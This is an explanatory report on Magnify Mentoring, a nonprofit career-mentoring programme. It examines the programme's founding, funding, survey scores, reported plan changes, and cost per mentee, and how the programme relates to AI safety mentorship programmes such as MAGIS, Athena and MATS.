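# Magnify Mentoring: its reported results and its role in AI safety careers

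## What Magnify Mentoring does and whom it serves

Magnify Mentoring is a nonprofit for people who want to do a lot of good with their careers. It pairs each of them with a more experienced volunteer, and the two meet about once a month for six months. Its mentees come from groups with few people in such careers. It has served women, non-binary people and trans people of any gender since its founding in 2019. Since 2024 it has also run rounds (cycles of matched mentoring) for people from poorer countries, low-income households and underrepresented ethnic groups.

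Magnify Mentoring grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its founder, Kathryn Mecrow-Flynn, posts updates as KMF on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and most of the public record on Magnify is what she and her colleagues have written there. Mentoring programmes like Magnify's are a form of field-building, which means helping people enter and advance in a field rather than doing its research. Magnify does this across several fields. An early version of the EA Forum's reference page, *Magnify Mentoring*, listed members including founders of public health organisations, leaders in alternatives to animal products, and researchers on the risks and opportunities of emerging technologies. AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, would fall under emerging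 technologies, but Magnify has announced no round for AI safety alone.

### Founding and change of name

Mecrow-Flynn began in human rights law, worked in five countries and then moved into philanthropic strategy, according to Effective Thesis' *Career Conversation with Kathryn Mecrow-Flynn, CEO of Magnify Mentoring*, the notice for an online careers event. In 2019 she and Catherine Low started the organisation as WANBAM, short for Women and Non-Binary Altruism Mentorship. They first consulted women, non-binary people and trans people, and came to think that mentorship was the most promising way to help. At the start, the organisation had fewer than forty mentors and a volunteer chief executive.

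WANBAM set out its reasons for offering mentoring in a September 2021 review of its first two years. In the 2019 EA Survey of people in the movement, 71% of respondents gave their gender as male. Women were twice as likely as men to cite a lack of diversity or welcomingness as a barrier to getting more involved. Personal contact came out as by far the most important factor in keeping people in the community, and it mattered more to women than to men. The founders inferred that mentoring would help attract and keep talented people and get them into careers where they could do a lot of good.

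That inference is reasonable, but the survey supports only the first half of it. The respondents were talking about personal contact in general, including contact with friends, colleagues and local groups. Only the programme's own results could show whether a monthly call with a stranger picked by a matching team has the same effect. The reasoning also shows that, in its early days, WANBAM aimed to keep people in the EA community as much as to help them into jobs.

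The organization was using the new name by July 2022. KMF did not explain the change in that month's announcement, though "Magnify Mentoring" drops the references to gender and altruism, and the same post invited volunteers to mentor in a possible round with no restrictions.

### How a round works

Applicants fill in an online form. In 2021 the team added detailed questions about involvement in EA because it had found that mentors had preferences about this as well as about a mentee's aptitude and career path. Staff read the forms, hold a short call with some applicants, and send each mentor the applications of people who might suit. They consider both people's availability and the mentee's goals, career path and the skills they hope to develop. If the mentor agrees, the two have a first meeting, and each then completes a short form on whether the match is a good one. They continue only if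 both are happy to. Magnify Mentoring wrote in April 2024 that the whole process normally takes four to six weeks.

After that, the pair meet once a month for six months, for 60 to 90 minutes each time. (In 2021, sessions lasted 30 to 90 minutes.) A mentee who attends every session therefore gets six to nine hours of a mentor's time. That could be plenty for someone weighing up a job offer, but it is still a short time, which matters when assessing a mentee's claim that the programme led to a change of career.

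Mentors usually use the first meeting to get acquainted and the second to set goals, according to KMF's *Insights into mentoring from WANBAM* (2021), a guide that grew out of discussions among the mentors. The mentors advised asking the mentee to think about goals beforehand, and splitting them into long-term and short-term ones. For example, a mentee who hopes to become head of staff might aim, over the six months, to find chances to build the relevant skills and to draw up a plan. The mentors also advised letting the mentee lead, listening before offering solutions, and asking before giving feedback. Booking meetings in advance helps because some mentees are so worried about wasting their mentor's time that they never get in touch. The mentors with the best reviews were kind and supportive, and managers and community-builders often did particularly well.

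The team added parts of this structure to fix early problems. The founders left the first sessions entirely open, but some pairs stopped meeting after a few sessions and others reported not knowing what to talk about. So the team wrote a Guidance Sheet, a set of optional prompts for six meetings. Not every pair uses it, but people commonly told the team that it was a good fallback and reduced awkwardness. The team also began checking in with pairs every month and holding an hour-long session at the start of each round where mentors trade advice.

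WANBAM had assumed that busy people would want only their monthly meeting, but mentors and mentees both said they wanted more, so the team set up a Slack group, peer groups and icebreaker events. It later added training, starting with a course that an outside trainer led over several sessions on confidence, negotiation, feedback and imposter syndrome. *Magnify Mentoring*, a donor profile by the effective-giving group Giving What We Can, also lists public speaking, building networks and setting boundaries as training topics.

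WANBAM acknowledged in its review the risk that a mentor might talk a gifted person into a less useful career than the one they would have chosen alone. The team had no evidence that this had happened, but that is only weak reassurance, because it had no good way of tracking changes of plan at that point. To reduce the risk, it gave mentees with several interests several mentors and encouraged everyone to talk to others in the network.

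At the end of the round, mentors and mentees fill in a survey. Among other things, they rate out of ten how much they agree with the statement "I recommend being a mentee" (or a mentor). From the third round, in 2021, the team also asked specific questions about changes of plan. Nearly every figure Magnify has published about its results comes from these surveys.

### More applicants than mentors

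Magnify often has more applicants than it can match with mentors, and it warned in April 2024 that the gap could be wider than usual in the round then opening. One way to narrow the gap is to give mentors more than one mentee each. Brian Tan, a reader of the 2021 guide, counted 62 active mentors and 117 mentees in the third round, nearly two mentees per mentor. That autumn the team was instead matching slightly fewer people, hoping for better pairings and a lighter load for mentors, and inviting many of those it could not place to training and networking events. Staff also hold one-off calls with people who don't get a mentor or who get in touch between rounds.

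Some people get a one-off call because it suits them better than a six-month pairing. KMF told Tan that she might introduce someone with many half-formed career ideas to a handful of people for one conversation each, and save the six-month pairing for someone with a definite aim, such as a promotion into management.

The shortage affects how the results should be interpreted. In 2021 the team especially wanted applicants who had already shown aptitude for a high-impact career, were committed to EA ideas and knew what they wanted from a mentor. Such people would probably have done well anyway, so when one of them gets a good job after six months of mentoring, part of the credit belongs to the qualities that got them selected.

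### Who may apply

WANBAM's rounds were for women, non-binary people and trans people of any gender with an interest in EA. When Tan asked in May 2021 whether men might get mentoring too, Mecrow-Flynn said the team was looking into it. She guessed that WANBAM rounds would alternate with rounds restricted to other groups, such as "Longtermist Entrepreneurs" and "Effective Animal Advocates", which would have sorted mentees by cause. Longtermists focus on effects on the far future, which includes much AI safety work as well as other causes.

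The team instead widened the programme to include people from more backgrounds. In November 2023, KMF announced in *KMF's Quick takes* a pilot for other groups with few members in Magnify's focus areas. If it went well, Magnify would keep its two rounds a year for women, non-binary and trans people and add one or two for the other groups. Applications for the pilot closed in April 2024. The organisers meant the pilot to be broadly inclusive and gave as examples people from low- and middle-income countries, people of colour and people from low-income households.

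In an undated comment, apparently from the first half of 2025, KMF wrote that the team had not agreed on whether to continue and that the decision would depend mostly on an assessment of the pilot's impact. The team had evidently decided to continue by July 2025, when KMF (2025), in *Magnify Mentoring*, invited applications from people of all genders from traditionally underrepresented groups, with much the same examples as before. A round for women, non-binary and trans people followed in October, when Magnify Mentoring reported having more than 250 mentors, in mid-career or later, from over 40 countries. Another round for the same groups took applications until the end of March 2026.

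Magnify's ties to EA loosened over the same years. In that undated comment, Mecrow-Flynn corrected another user who had described Magnify as a project to diversify the EA community. She wrote that this had been the initial focus, but that the strategy was now to support the careers and wellbeing of people in evidence-based work "with or without an EA link". She said she did not want anyone to rule themselves out of applying. In its invitations, the team looked for "enthusiasm and commitment to EA ideas" in 2021 and for people "ambitious and rigorous in their altruism" by 2025. Applicants today need not belong to the movement or favour any particular cause, so the number of Magnify mentees does not show how many people are heading for AI safety, or even how many are in EA.

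### Recruitment and the team

Magnify now divides its work into community, mentorship and recruitment. Recruitment began as a referral service for EA organisations that wanted a more diverse pool of candidates. Staff encouraged promising people to apply and supported them through the process. From July 2022, job-seekers from underrepresented backgrounds could register without joining the mentoring programme. Magnify added a database of job-seekers in November 2023, and by then it was inviting recruiters at any organisation doing evidence-based work to improve the world to use the service.

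In February 2026 Mecrow-Flynn set out to hire someone for this stream. *Magnify Mentoring are hiring a Recruitment Program Manager!* (KMF, 2026) describes a post of three days a week at $36,000 a year. At the start of each mentoring cycle, the manager would call every mentee who was looking for work. They would also get to know hiring managers across a "broad, multi-cause spectrum" of organisations and encourage suitable people to apply. This may be the most direct help Magnify can give a field short of staff, because a referral leads to a particular vacancy and monthly mentoring usually does not. But the advertisement describes a planned service and gives no figures for how many people Magnify had referred or how many got jobs.

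KMF also wrote there that the small team mentors around 200 people a year and makes matches three or four times a year. WANBAM ran on volunteers until 2020, when it took on one full-time member of staff. Magnify advertised for its first additional employee, a project manager for the community, only in April 2024. Effective Thesis puts the wider network at over 500 community members in more than 50 countries. Since Magnify had already mentored more than 400 people by 2022, that figure presumably covers only current members.

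### Funding

By September 2021 WANBAM had received $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, $55,000 from private donors and $27,000 from the Animal Welfare Fund, a total of $182,000. Both funds belong to EA Funds, which collects donations and passes them on as grants. According to EA Funds, the Infrastructure Fund was previously called the EA Meta Fund. It still had that name in July 2020, when its managers, Ding, Foster and colleagues (2020), recommended $80,000 for WANBAM. The remaining $20,000 of the Infrastructure Fund's $100,000 must have come from an earlier grant, in March 2020.

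| Date | Funder | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | EA Meta Fund (later EA Infrastructure Fund) | $20,000, by subtraction |
| July 2020 | EA Meta Fund | $80,000 |
| 2021 | Animal Welfare Fund | $27,000 |
| By September 2021 | Private donors | $55,000 |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $320,000 over two years |

The largest grant came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, whose support Mecrow-Flynn announced in November 2023. It was for general support, so Magnify could decide how to spend it. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its focus area of "growing and empowering the EA community", which means it was funding movement-building, regardless of which causes the mentees went on to work in. If Magnify was mentoring about 200 people a year by then, the grant came to roughly $800 for each of them, before counting other donations or the mentors' unpaid hours. It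 is unclear whether that is good value. Giving What We Can lists Magnify among the programmes it supports, but it has no further information on Magnify's cost-effectiveness and does not evaluate individual charities itself.

A two-year grant from 2023 would have run out by about the end of 2025. In forum posts from 2025 and early 2026, Mecrow-Flynn mentions neither a renewal nor a new funder, although Magnify had enough money in February 2026 to advertise a new salaried post.

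## The first results, 2019 to 2021

WANBAM's first results come from three rounds between December 2019 and August 2021, before it changed its name to Magnify Mentoring and widened its entry rules. These figures still matter because they show what the first funders thought they were paying for, and because WANBAM already relied on the survey question that Magnify used for years afterwards.

### What the EA Meta Fund paid for

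In March 2020 the managers of the EA Meta Fund recommended $20,000 for WANBAM. The money would let Mecrow-Flynn hire contractors, cover expenses and spend more time on the project, which she had been running in her spare time. The managers thought mentoring might keep more women and non-binary people in the movement at a small cost. They wrote in EA Funds' *March 2020* (2020) that its effects were "challenging to measure". They also expected early grants like this one to be more valuable as experiments than for their direct benefits.

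The managers reasoned that a small grant to one mentoring programme can help only a few dozen people, but what funders learn from it could be worth more than the grant. Funders could support many more programmes like it if it shows that mentoring works, or put their money elsewhere if it shows the opposite. The managers gave the same reason, in the same words, for three other young projects in that round, so it was their standard case for early funding and had little to do with mentoring in particular.

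However, a trial is informative only if someone can measure its result, and the managers had just said that this would be hard. They named no result in their published reasons that would count as success or failure. They also described WANBAM's first round as successful, although it had two months left to run according to WANBAM's own dates.

Earlier research suggested that the effect would be modest. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence*, a study of mentoring for female undergraduates, cites a meta-analysis of 166 studies in which students with mentors did slightly better than students without. The correlation between having a mentor and academic success was 0.19, so mentoring accounted for less than 4% of the variation in that success. Detecting an effect that small would normally take a little over 200 people, some with mentors and some without. WANBAM had about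 60 pairings and no comparison group.

By July the managers were ready to make "a larger bet" and recommended $80,000 so that Mecrow-Flynn, who was by then spending about half her time on WANBAM, could work on it full-time. In EA Funds' *July 2020* (2020), they cited the 60 or so pairings, a rise in applications from 72 in November 2019 to 97 in June 2020, and the 62% of participants who had given 10 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend WANBAM to a friend. They were also impressed by the senior people who had agreed to be mentors and board directors.

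A 35% rise in applications is good evidence that people wanted mentors, but it is little evidence that the mentors helped. The managers had more direct measures of benefit for some other grantees in the same grant round. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had tracked 11 job placements, and a Norwegian donation site had used donor surveys to estimate that about 30% of the money it raised would not have come in otherwise. WANBAM had no comparable figure, which is understandable because it had finished its first round of mentoring only in May.

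The managers also left most of their reservations out of the report, so the public reasons are mostly those in favour. When a reader asked about this in the comments on the forum copy by Ding and colleagues, the new head of EA Funds replied that published criticism can damage people's reputations and careers. One of the managers added that careful write-ups of their concerns would have been two or three times as long.

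### Who took part

*WANBAM* (KMF, September 2021) reviewed the program's first two years. The team had matched over 300 people since late 2019 and had over 100 volunteer mentors. Participants lived in over 30 countries, on every inhabited continent.

The total of 300 probably includes people who had barely started. The first round had about 60 pairings and the third had 117 mentees. Even if WANBAM had accepted all 97 people who applied for the second round in June 2020, the three finished rounds would add up to only 274. The fourth round was just beginning when KMF wrote, and its mentees would make up the difference. An early version of the EA Forum's reference page has a figure of over 230, which may be the count for the finished rounds.

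About 40% of mentees were people of colour, while 87% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey identified as white. KMF suspected that part of this gap came from who chose to answer the survey, but WANBAM was evidently reaching many people outside the movement's usual membership.

In one round of 120 mentees, 67% said they were interested in emerging technologies, 56% in public policy and politics, 49% in international development and 30% in animal advocacy; they could choose more than one. According to EA Funds' *July 2021* (2021), the Animal Welfare Fund's $27,000 covered the roughly one quarter of WANBAM's budget that went to animal welfare. This implies a total budget of around $108,000.

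### The survey scores

The table shows the average scores out of ten for the recommendation statement in the end-of-round survey and for a statement that the pairing was productive and suitable. WANBAM did not ask about the pairing in Round 1.

| Round | Mentees: recommend | Mentees: good pairing | Mentors: recommend | Mentors: good pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (December 2019 to May 2020) | 8.84 | n/a | 7.9 | n/a |
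| 2 (July 2020 to January 2021) | 9.22 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| 3 (February to August 2021) | 9.3 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 8.4 |

The mentors' recommendation score rose by 1.2 points and the mentees' by about half a point, though the mentees' score had less room to rise. At the start of Round 3, WANBAM began holding sessions for mentors to trade advice, which may have helped. But mentors who disliked the first two rounds may have stopped volunteering, which would raise the average even if nobody's experience improved. KMF did not give the number of respondents, so small changes such as the mentees' rise from 9.22 to 9.3 could easily be due to chance.

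A recommendation score measures how people felt about taking part. A mentee whose career had not changed might still give the programme ten out of ten because her mentor was kind, because she made friends or because six free conversations took little of her time.

Some participants may also have been unhappy despite these averages. If the 62% who gave ten out of ten in the grant report were answering the Round 1 survey, their scores contributed 6.2 points to the overall average. That average must lie between the mentors' 7.9 and the mentees' 8.84, so the other 38% must have averaged between about 4.5 and 7, depending on what share of respondents were mentors.

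People who evaluate training often use the Kirkpatrick model, which has four levels: whether participants liked the training, what they learned, whether their behavior changed, and whether the intended results followed. *Group mentorship for undergraduate medical students*, a review, places satisfaction at the first level. *The role of Allied Health Professions and Nursing Research Internships*, an evaluation of research internships for health workers, places career progression at the fourth. WANBAM's scores are at the first level, but the career advancement it hoped for is at the fourth.

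Other programmes have asked mentees about the fourth level directly. *The role of mentoring in academic career progression* describes a survey of the Academy of Medical Sciences' mentoring scheme, in which 19% of mentees said the scheme had had a very positive impact on their careers and 40% a fairly positive one. A further 35% said it had had no impact, and 6% did not know. These answers are still opinions, but unlike a recommendation score, they show how many mentees noticed no effect on their careers.

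Magnify was still quoting the Round 3 score, as 9.28, when KMF invited applications in 2024. This was fair, since someone deciding whether to apply will want to know whether earlier mentees were glad they had applied.

### The early career outcomes

WANBAM did not ask mentees about plan changes (changes in their career or career plans) until Round 3, and most of the outcomes in the review come from that round. Round 3 had ended only the month before the review, so its mentees had had little time to change jobs.

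In May 2021, in the comments on KMF's mentoring guide, Brian Tan asked how many mentees had found better jobs or gone on to further study, and how much of this would have happened anyway. KMF agreed that a report on this should come next, if the team had the capacity. Her September review instead described individual outcomes for at most seven people, and used phrases such as "a number of" and "multiple" for other outcomes.

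Two mentees won early-career funding from Open Philanthropy. One gave the programme its strongest credit, describing the support from WANBAM, the mentor and people met through the programme as "a major part of getting to this stage". KMF did not quote the other. A new employee at a large organisation that supports the EA movement said WANBAM had played a "major role" in their applying, a slightly weaker claim than crediting it with the job.

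In two other cases KMF quoted no such tribute, but mentoring could plausibly have made the difference. One mentor recommended a research policy fellowship to her mentee, who applied and got it. The mentee may not have found the fellowship otherwise. Another mentee went on to work on a longtermist project with her mentor, whom she had presumably met through WANBAM.

One mentee reported securing Open Philanthropy funding, with WANBAM's support, for a master's degree researching longtermist concerns. The mentee estimated a 70% chance of dropping out without the funding. WANBAM's effect on that risk also depends on how much its support raised the mentee's chance of getting the funding, which the mentee did not estimate. If the increase was 20 percentage points, for example, and the funding removed the whole risk of dropping out, WANBAM's support would have reduced the risk by 14 percentage points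 (0.2 × 0.7).

The mentors' contribution to the promotions is less clear. A number of mentees won promotions at EA-aligned organisations with their mentors' guidance, and one got an internship in the UK civil service after guidance from her mentor. The guidance could have been decisive, or it could have been some encouragement before an interview. Several mentees said their increased confidence led them to apply for high-impact roles, but KMF did not report how many got one. Some of the people WANBAM referred to employers also got competitive jobs, though this was due more to its recruitment service than to the monthly meetings.

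Most mentees reported making several supportive connections, learning of useful resources and getting help with difficult situations. On careers, the review shows only that good outcomes sometimes followed mentoring and that a few people gave it much of the credit. Seven out of 300 mentees, or about 2%, is not a meaningful success rate, because it counts everyone WANBAM had not asked as a failure.

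### Faults, remedies and risks

WANBAM was frank about its early faults, including pairs that stopped meeting and a lack of contact between participants. The team set up the Guidance Sheet and the Slack group in response, and also ran six icebreaker events a round. Applicants for Round 3 asked for training on imposter syndrome more than on any other topic, so the team began designing a course with mental health experts.

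By September 2021 the team's main concern was the quality of the matches. In Round 2, mentors had rated their pairings a full point lower than mentees had. To improve the matches, the team used the new questions about EA on the application form, held screening calls with applicants, and reduced the intake slightly. The calls and smaller intake began only in Round 4, so they can't explain why the mentors' rating had already risen to 8.4 in Round 3.

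A harder problem was the risk that a mentor would steer a talented person towards less useful work. A recommendation score cannot show this, because a mentee who is happy with bad advice may still give full marks. KMF planned to consult professionals in the EA community about how to track changes of plan. In the meantime, the team gave some mentees several mentors, introduced some especially talented mentees to professionals outside WANBAM, and encouraged mentees to take part in the wider EA community. A second adviser may well catch one mentor's mistake, but many of these advisers belonged to the same movement and would have been less likely to catch a mistake that most of its members shared.

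## The 2024-25 impact report

Magnify published its 2024-25 impact report on its website in July 2025, and KMF listed the main figures on the EA Forum. The forum's reference page on Magnify, which KMF has edited, lists no posts announcing a later report.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Mentors | 210, from 39 countries |
| Mentees | 203, from 51 countries |
| Plan changes among survey respondents | 24 |
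| Accelerations among survey respondents | 10 |
| "Highlights" of helping organisations by mentoring their leaders | 5 |
| Mentees' average recommendation score, all rounds | 8.87 out of 10 |
| Mentees' average recommendation score, latest round | 9.13 out of 10 |

The counts of plan changes and accelerations improve on the 2021 review, which described a handful of successes and gave no totals. They are also closer to the founder's test. In an undated forum comment, KMF wrote that she judges whether her programme is worth continuing by "what concrete actions resulted from the connections".

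However, the counts are hard to interpret because KMF's summary does not define a plan change or an acceleration, or give the number of respondents, the survey dates or the causes people moved into.

### Mentors and mentees

In the same announcement, KMF described a network of over 250 mentors from over 40 countries, but did not explain why this differs from the report's 210 mentors from 39 countries. Most likely, 210 people were mentors during the period the report covers, and the larger figure was everyone in the network by July 2025, including new recruits.

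Either way, Magnify had at least one mentor for every mentee, compared with nearly two mentees per mentor in Round 3. This is surprising because applicants have often outnumbered mentors. But an available mentor in global health is of little use to an applicant who wants advice on animal advocacy, and some of the 210 mentors may not have had a mentee.

The figure of 203 mentees fits the "around 200 people per year" that KMF gave in February 2026. Hautala and JDBauman (2025), in *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*, put the number at about 300 a year, in cohorts of 100. Their list began as an exercise among career advisers at a London conference, and they warned readers not to treat it as authoritative. They may have multiplied a typical cohort by three rounds. Magnify's own figure is probably more accurate, although "2024-2025" could cover more than twelve months.

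### How many mentees changed their plans

The 24 reported plan changes equal 12% of the 203 mentees, but the share who changed their plans could be higher because KMF's wording implies that some mentees did not answer the survey. If 80 answered, for example, 30% of respondents reported a change. Both percentages assume that nobody reported two changes.

The 24 changes may not come from the 203 mentees. KMF wrote only that they were "among those who responded to a survey", and Magnify could also have surveyed people from earlier years. If so, 203 would be the wrong number to divide by, and the people from earlier years would have had longer to change jobs.

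Some of the 203, however, may have had no chance to answer. Magnify took applications for one round until 18 March 2025. With four to six weeks for matching and six months of meetings, that round would have ended in about October, three months after the report came out. If the 203 include mentees from that round, those mentees were still being mentored when the report came out.

The mentees who answered were probably not typical, which makes a low response rate matter more. A mentee with a new job has good news to share and may feel grateful, while one whose pairing ended after two meetings may ignore the email. Suppose that 80 of the 203 answered, and that the other 123 changed their plans at half the respondents' rate, or 15%. Magnify would then have missed about 18 changes, and the share for all mentees would be about 21%.

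The plan changes Magnify counted could include a new job in a different field or an intention to apply for one. They could also include changes for the worse, since a mentee who gladly took bad advice would presumably be counted too.

The value of an acceleration depends on how much time the mentee saved. Ten people would save two and a half years in total if each reached a career step three months early, but ten years if each reached it a year early. Some people may appear in both counts, since a mentee can change plans and then carry out the new plan sooner than expected. Adding the two figures to say that Magnify helped 34 people could therefore count some people twice.

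### What would have happened anyway

The 24 changes presumably leave out those that mentees thought had nothing to do with Magnify, but mentees cannot easily judge whether Magnify made a difference. Someone who talks to a mentor every month while looking for work will naturally link the job she finds to the mentoring, even if she would have taken the same job without it. A mentee may also make the opposite error and forget that a mentor's passing remark first gave her the idea.

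It is especially hard to guess what mentees would have done without Magnify because its applicants are already thinking about their careers. Magnify also tells them that mentees do best when they have clear goals, which probably attracts people who are ready to act. Applicants who don't get a place can seek help elsewhere. Hautala and JDBauman estimated that 80,000 Hours alone advises 1,400 to 1,600 people a year, typically in a single call.

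Suppose again that 80 mentees answered and 24 of them credited Magnify with a plan change. If 18 of the 24 would have made the same change anyway, Magnify caused six changes, and the programme raised the share who changed plans from 22.5% to 30%. If only four would have, it caused 20, but the impact report would contain the same line in either case.

Magnify could learn more by surveying applicants it was unable to match. The comparison would be imperfect, because staff and mentors choose the people who seem most suitable, and those people would probably do better even without a mentor. Choosing at random among equally suitable applicants would solve that problem. But Magnify would need over 500 people in each group to reliably detect a difference as small as the one between 22.5% and 30%, and it mentors only about 200 a year.

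As an easier check, Magnify could ask every applicant before matching what they expect to be doing in a year, then compare the answers with what mentees actually did. This would not establish what caused a change, but it would identify the mentees who carried out a plan they already had.

### The recommendation score since 2021

Mentees' average recommendation score rose from 9.28 in Round 3 to 9.4 in Round 4, according to KMF. In April 2024 KMF wrote that the score had been "consistently over 9/10" in recent rounds. The 8.87 in the impact report is therefore lower, though still high and about the same as in Round 1.

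The latest round scored 9.13, above the recent average of 8.87, so at least one other recent round must have scored below 8.87. If the average covers two rounds of equal size, the other scored 8.61. If it covers three, the other two averaged 8.74.

KMF may instead have meant every round since 2019. Round 1 was slightly below 8.87, but Rounds 2 to 4 were all above 9.2 and would easily outweigh it. At least one later round would still have to be below 8.87, probably by more than Round 1 was.

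The 2024 pilot round for other underrepresented groups is an obvious possible cause, because its unusually severe shortage of mentors could have led to poorer matches. KMF did not publish the pilot's score, but the pilot's impact assessment was probably not bad, since Magnify later ran another round of the same kind.

The cause may also have been a few unhappy mentees. In a survey with 40 responses, three people giving a 2 out of 10 instead of a 9 would lower the average by about half a point.

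KMF was still quoting the scores from Rounds 3 and 4 when she invited applications in February 2025, about three years after Round 4 ended. Applicants would have learned more from a recent score, even a lower one. The impact report corrected this about four months later.

### What a mentee costs

The roughly $800 per mentee from Open Philanthropy's *Magnify Mentoring General Support* grant is what one funder gave, not what Magnify spent. Magnify received $160,000 and spent $131,684 in the year to April 2025, according to Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes US nonprofits' tax filings. Its spending comes to about $650 for each of the 203 mentees, if the tax year and the impact report cover roughly the same period.

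Some of that money paid for the community and for recruitment, so the mentoring itself cost less. But the $650 excludes the time that mentors volunteer. At $50 an hour, which may be too low for mid-career professionals, six to nine hours of meetings would be worth $300 to $450. That would bring the full cost to roughly $950 to $1,100 per mentee.

Magnify has become more expensive to run. It spent almost twice as much in the year to April 2025 as in the year to April 2022, when it spent $68,401 and was already running two rounds a year, at least one of them with over 100 mentees. It has since advertised for more staff. Its budget is still modest, however. The chief executive's pay of $88,889 made up about two-thirds of spending in the year to April 2025, and Lucidodata, another site that compiles tax data, places that pay in the bottom quarter for similar posts in Washington.

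The year's spending comes to about $5,500 for each of the 24 reported plan changes. If Magnify caused only six of them, as in the example above, the cost rises to about $22,000 each. Neither figure is a proper estimate of cost-effectiveness, because nobody has published how many changes Magnify caused or how much good they did.

Giving What We Can's listing does not fill this gap, because it means only that Magnify appears, from public information, to work on a high-impact problem and take "a reasonably promising approach".

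A new donation might also achieve less than the average cost suggests. Magnify had $312,826 in assets in April 2025, enough for more than two years of spending at that year's rate. It also had other backers, including the Laidir Foundation, which gave $50,000 in 2023 according to the grants database Granted. When applicants outnumber suitable mentors, more money helps only if Magnify can use it to find mentors or improve its other services.

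### The case for the programme

Magnify could be good value even if most of the 24 plan changes would have happened anyway, provided the remaining few were important. If a donor would pay $50,000 to move one more person into a high-impact career, three such moves would justify everything Magnify spent in the year to April 2025. With the mentors' time included, it would take four or five.

The cost is so low mainly because the mentors are volunteers. Paying over 200 experienced professionals would add substantially to the budget, and some might not mentor for money. Magnify's staff can concentrate on finding suitable pairs and helping them when something goes wrong.

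A count of plan changes also leaves out some of the most useful things a mentor can do. A mentee who was about to leave a valuable job may decide to stay after talking it over, and she would probably report no change. Another may get better at managing people without changing her plans. In a comment on Magnify Mentoring's July 2022 announcement, one participant called the programme "a really helpful and positive experience", a description that would fit whether or not the participant changed careers.

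KMF's announcements list such benefits, including confidence, practical advice and support during difficult periods, but give no numbers for them. She gave much the same list in April 2024, before the pilot round began, so it is better read as a general description of the programme than as a finding from 2024-25.

The five cases in which Magnify helped an organisation by mentoring its leader could matter more than five cases of helping a junior mentee. A director who learns to handle a dispute or delegate work can make a whole team more effective, while a junior mentee's progress mostly affects one career. KMF called these cases "highlights", so she probably picked good examples rather than trying to count every leader Magnify had helped.

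## What links Magnify to AI safety careers

Magnify's two main forum posts about its results, from 2021 and 2025, do not report how many mentees went into AI safety or AI policy. Anywhere from none to all of the 24 plan changes that KMF reported in 2025 could have led to work in AI safety.

The true number is probably more than zero, since two-thirds of the mentees in one early round were interested in emerging technologies. But that category also includes subjects such as biotechnology, and many people who list an interest never work in it. Magnify could get a much better figure by asking everyone who reports a plan change which cause they moved into.

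The reported outcomes closest to AI safety are four cases from the 2021 review: a master's degree on longtermist concerns, a longtermist project, a research policy fellowship and a civil service internship. KMF did not describe any of them as AI safety work. The master's student could be studying how to prevent engineered pandemics or what people alive today owe to future generations, and the policy fellow could be working on farm animals or foreign aid. Some of these four people may well have worked on AI, as may the two mentees who won early-career funding from Open Philanthropy, whose fields KMF also did not name.

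Testimonials don't establish whether Magnify leads people into AI safety careers. In the comments on Lilly's *Things that can make EA a good place for women* (2023), Mecrow-Flynn mentioned that Magnify had nearly run short of money, and several people wrote in support. One called Magnify and its founder "pivotal for my career direction, success, and emotional health". Another had received help in 2020 with applications to several EA organisations and had since become a mentor. Neither named a field, and EA organisations work on many causes, from malaria to AI. The most grateful participants also tend to be the ones who respond to an appeal for funds.

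### The Epoch and FRI programme

The clearest documented link between Magnify and work on AI is Mecrow-Flynn, who in the summer of 2023 advised a mentorship programme in AI forecasting for women, non-binary people and trans people of all genders. Its hosts were Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better forecasts.

Epoch AI (2023) planned the programme to run online from 3 July to 1 September, with three mentors from each organisation. Mentees would work in pairs on original research, choosing from projects their mentor offered. One possible project was to estimate how much computing power the large AI companies had. Another was to test whether integrated assessment models, which economists use to study climate change, could be applied to AI. Applicants had to be over 21 but needed no particular experience, and those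 who got in could ask for a $1,000 stipend.

Epoch expected each mentee to work at least ten hours a week, including one meeting with the mentor and another with the whole group. Over nine weeks that is at least 90 hours, mostly spent on research, compared with six to nine hours of conversation for a Magnify mentee. Epoch and FRI mentees could also finish with research to show an employer, which Magnify's monthly meetings are not designed to produce.

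Epoch listed Mecrow-Flynn as a programme adviser but did not describe her advice. She had been running a mentoring scheme for more than three years, so she may have helped the hosts find applicants or support the mentoring pairs. The hosts supplied the mentors and projects, Epoch's staff coordinated the programme, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy advised on the research. Any resulting papers or jobs would therefore be mainly the hosts' achievement. Mecrow-Flynn seems to have agreed, since she listed the Epoch and FRI programme separately from Magnify's work when a reader of Lilly's post asked where to donate.

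Epoch wrote its announcement before the programme began, so it is evidence of what the hosts intended, not of what the mentees went on to do. Forecasting is also related to AI safety but distinct from it. An estimate of how fast AI is improving can be as useful to an investor deciding what to buy as to a safety researcher deciding what to work on.

### Programmes built for AI safety

Mentorship in AGI Safety (MAGIS) is the AI safety programme most like Magnify. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) AI Safety Quest and Sci.STEPS set up MAGIS to connect volunteer mentors with people who want to take their next career step. The launch announcement, *Mentorship in AGI Safety (MAGIS)*, asked mentors for at least six one-hour meetings over three months. Pairs met about six times on average, according to the organisers' later *Call for mentors from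 AI Safety and academia*. A MAGIS mentee therefore gets about as much of a mentor's time as a Magnify mentee, but in half as many months and from someone who works in or close to AI safety.

Athena is a research mentorship programme for women in technical AI safety. Its first round, in early 2024, had 13 fellows and 12 mentors, and combined a week in Oxford with two months of remote work. By autumn 2025 the remote part had grown to ten weeks, according to *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*, a listing on an EA website.

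MATS, a research fellowship, is larger than Magnify and much harder to get into. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* A language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants and graded the rest on their research, technical and soft skills. Around 600 then applied to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18 of the original applicants. Mecrow-Flynn had 200 applications for one Magnify round in 2023. If that round had about 100 places, as earlier ones did, about half of the applicants got in.

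| Programme | Purpose | Length | Selection | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnify | Career mentoring across many causes | Six monthly meetings | Staff and mentors choose suitable matches | 24 plan changes, causes not given |
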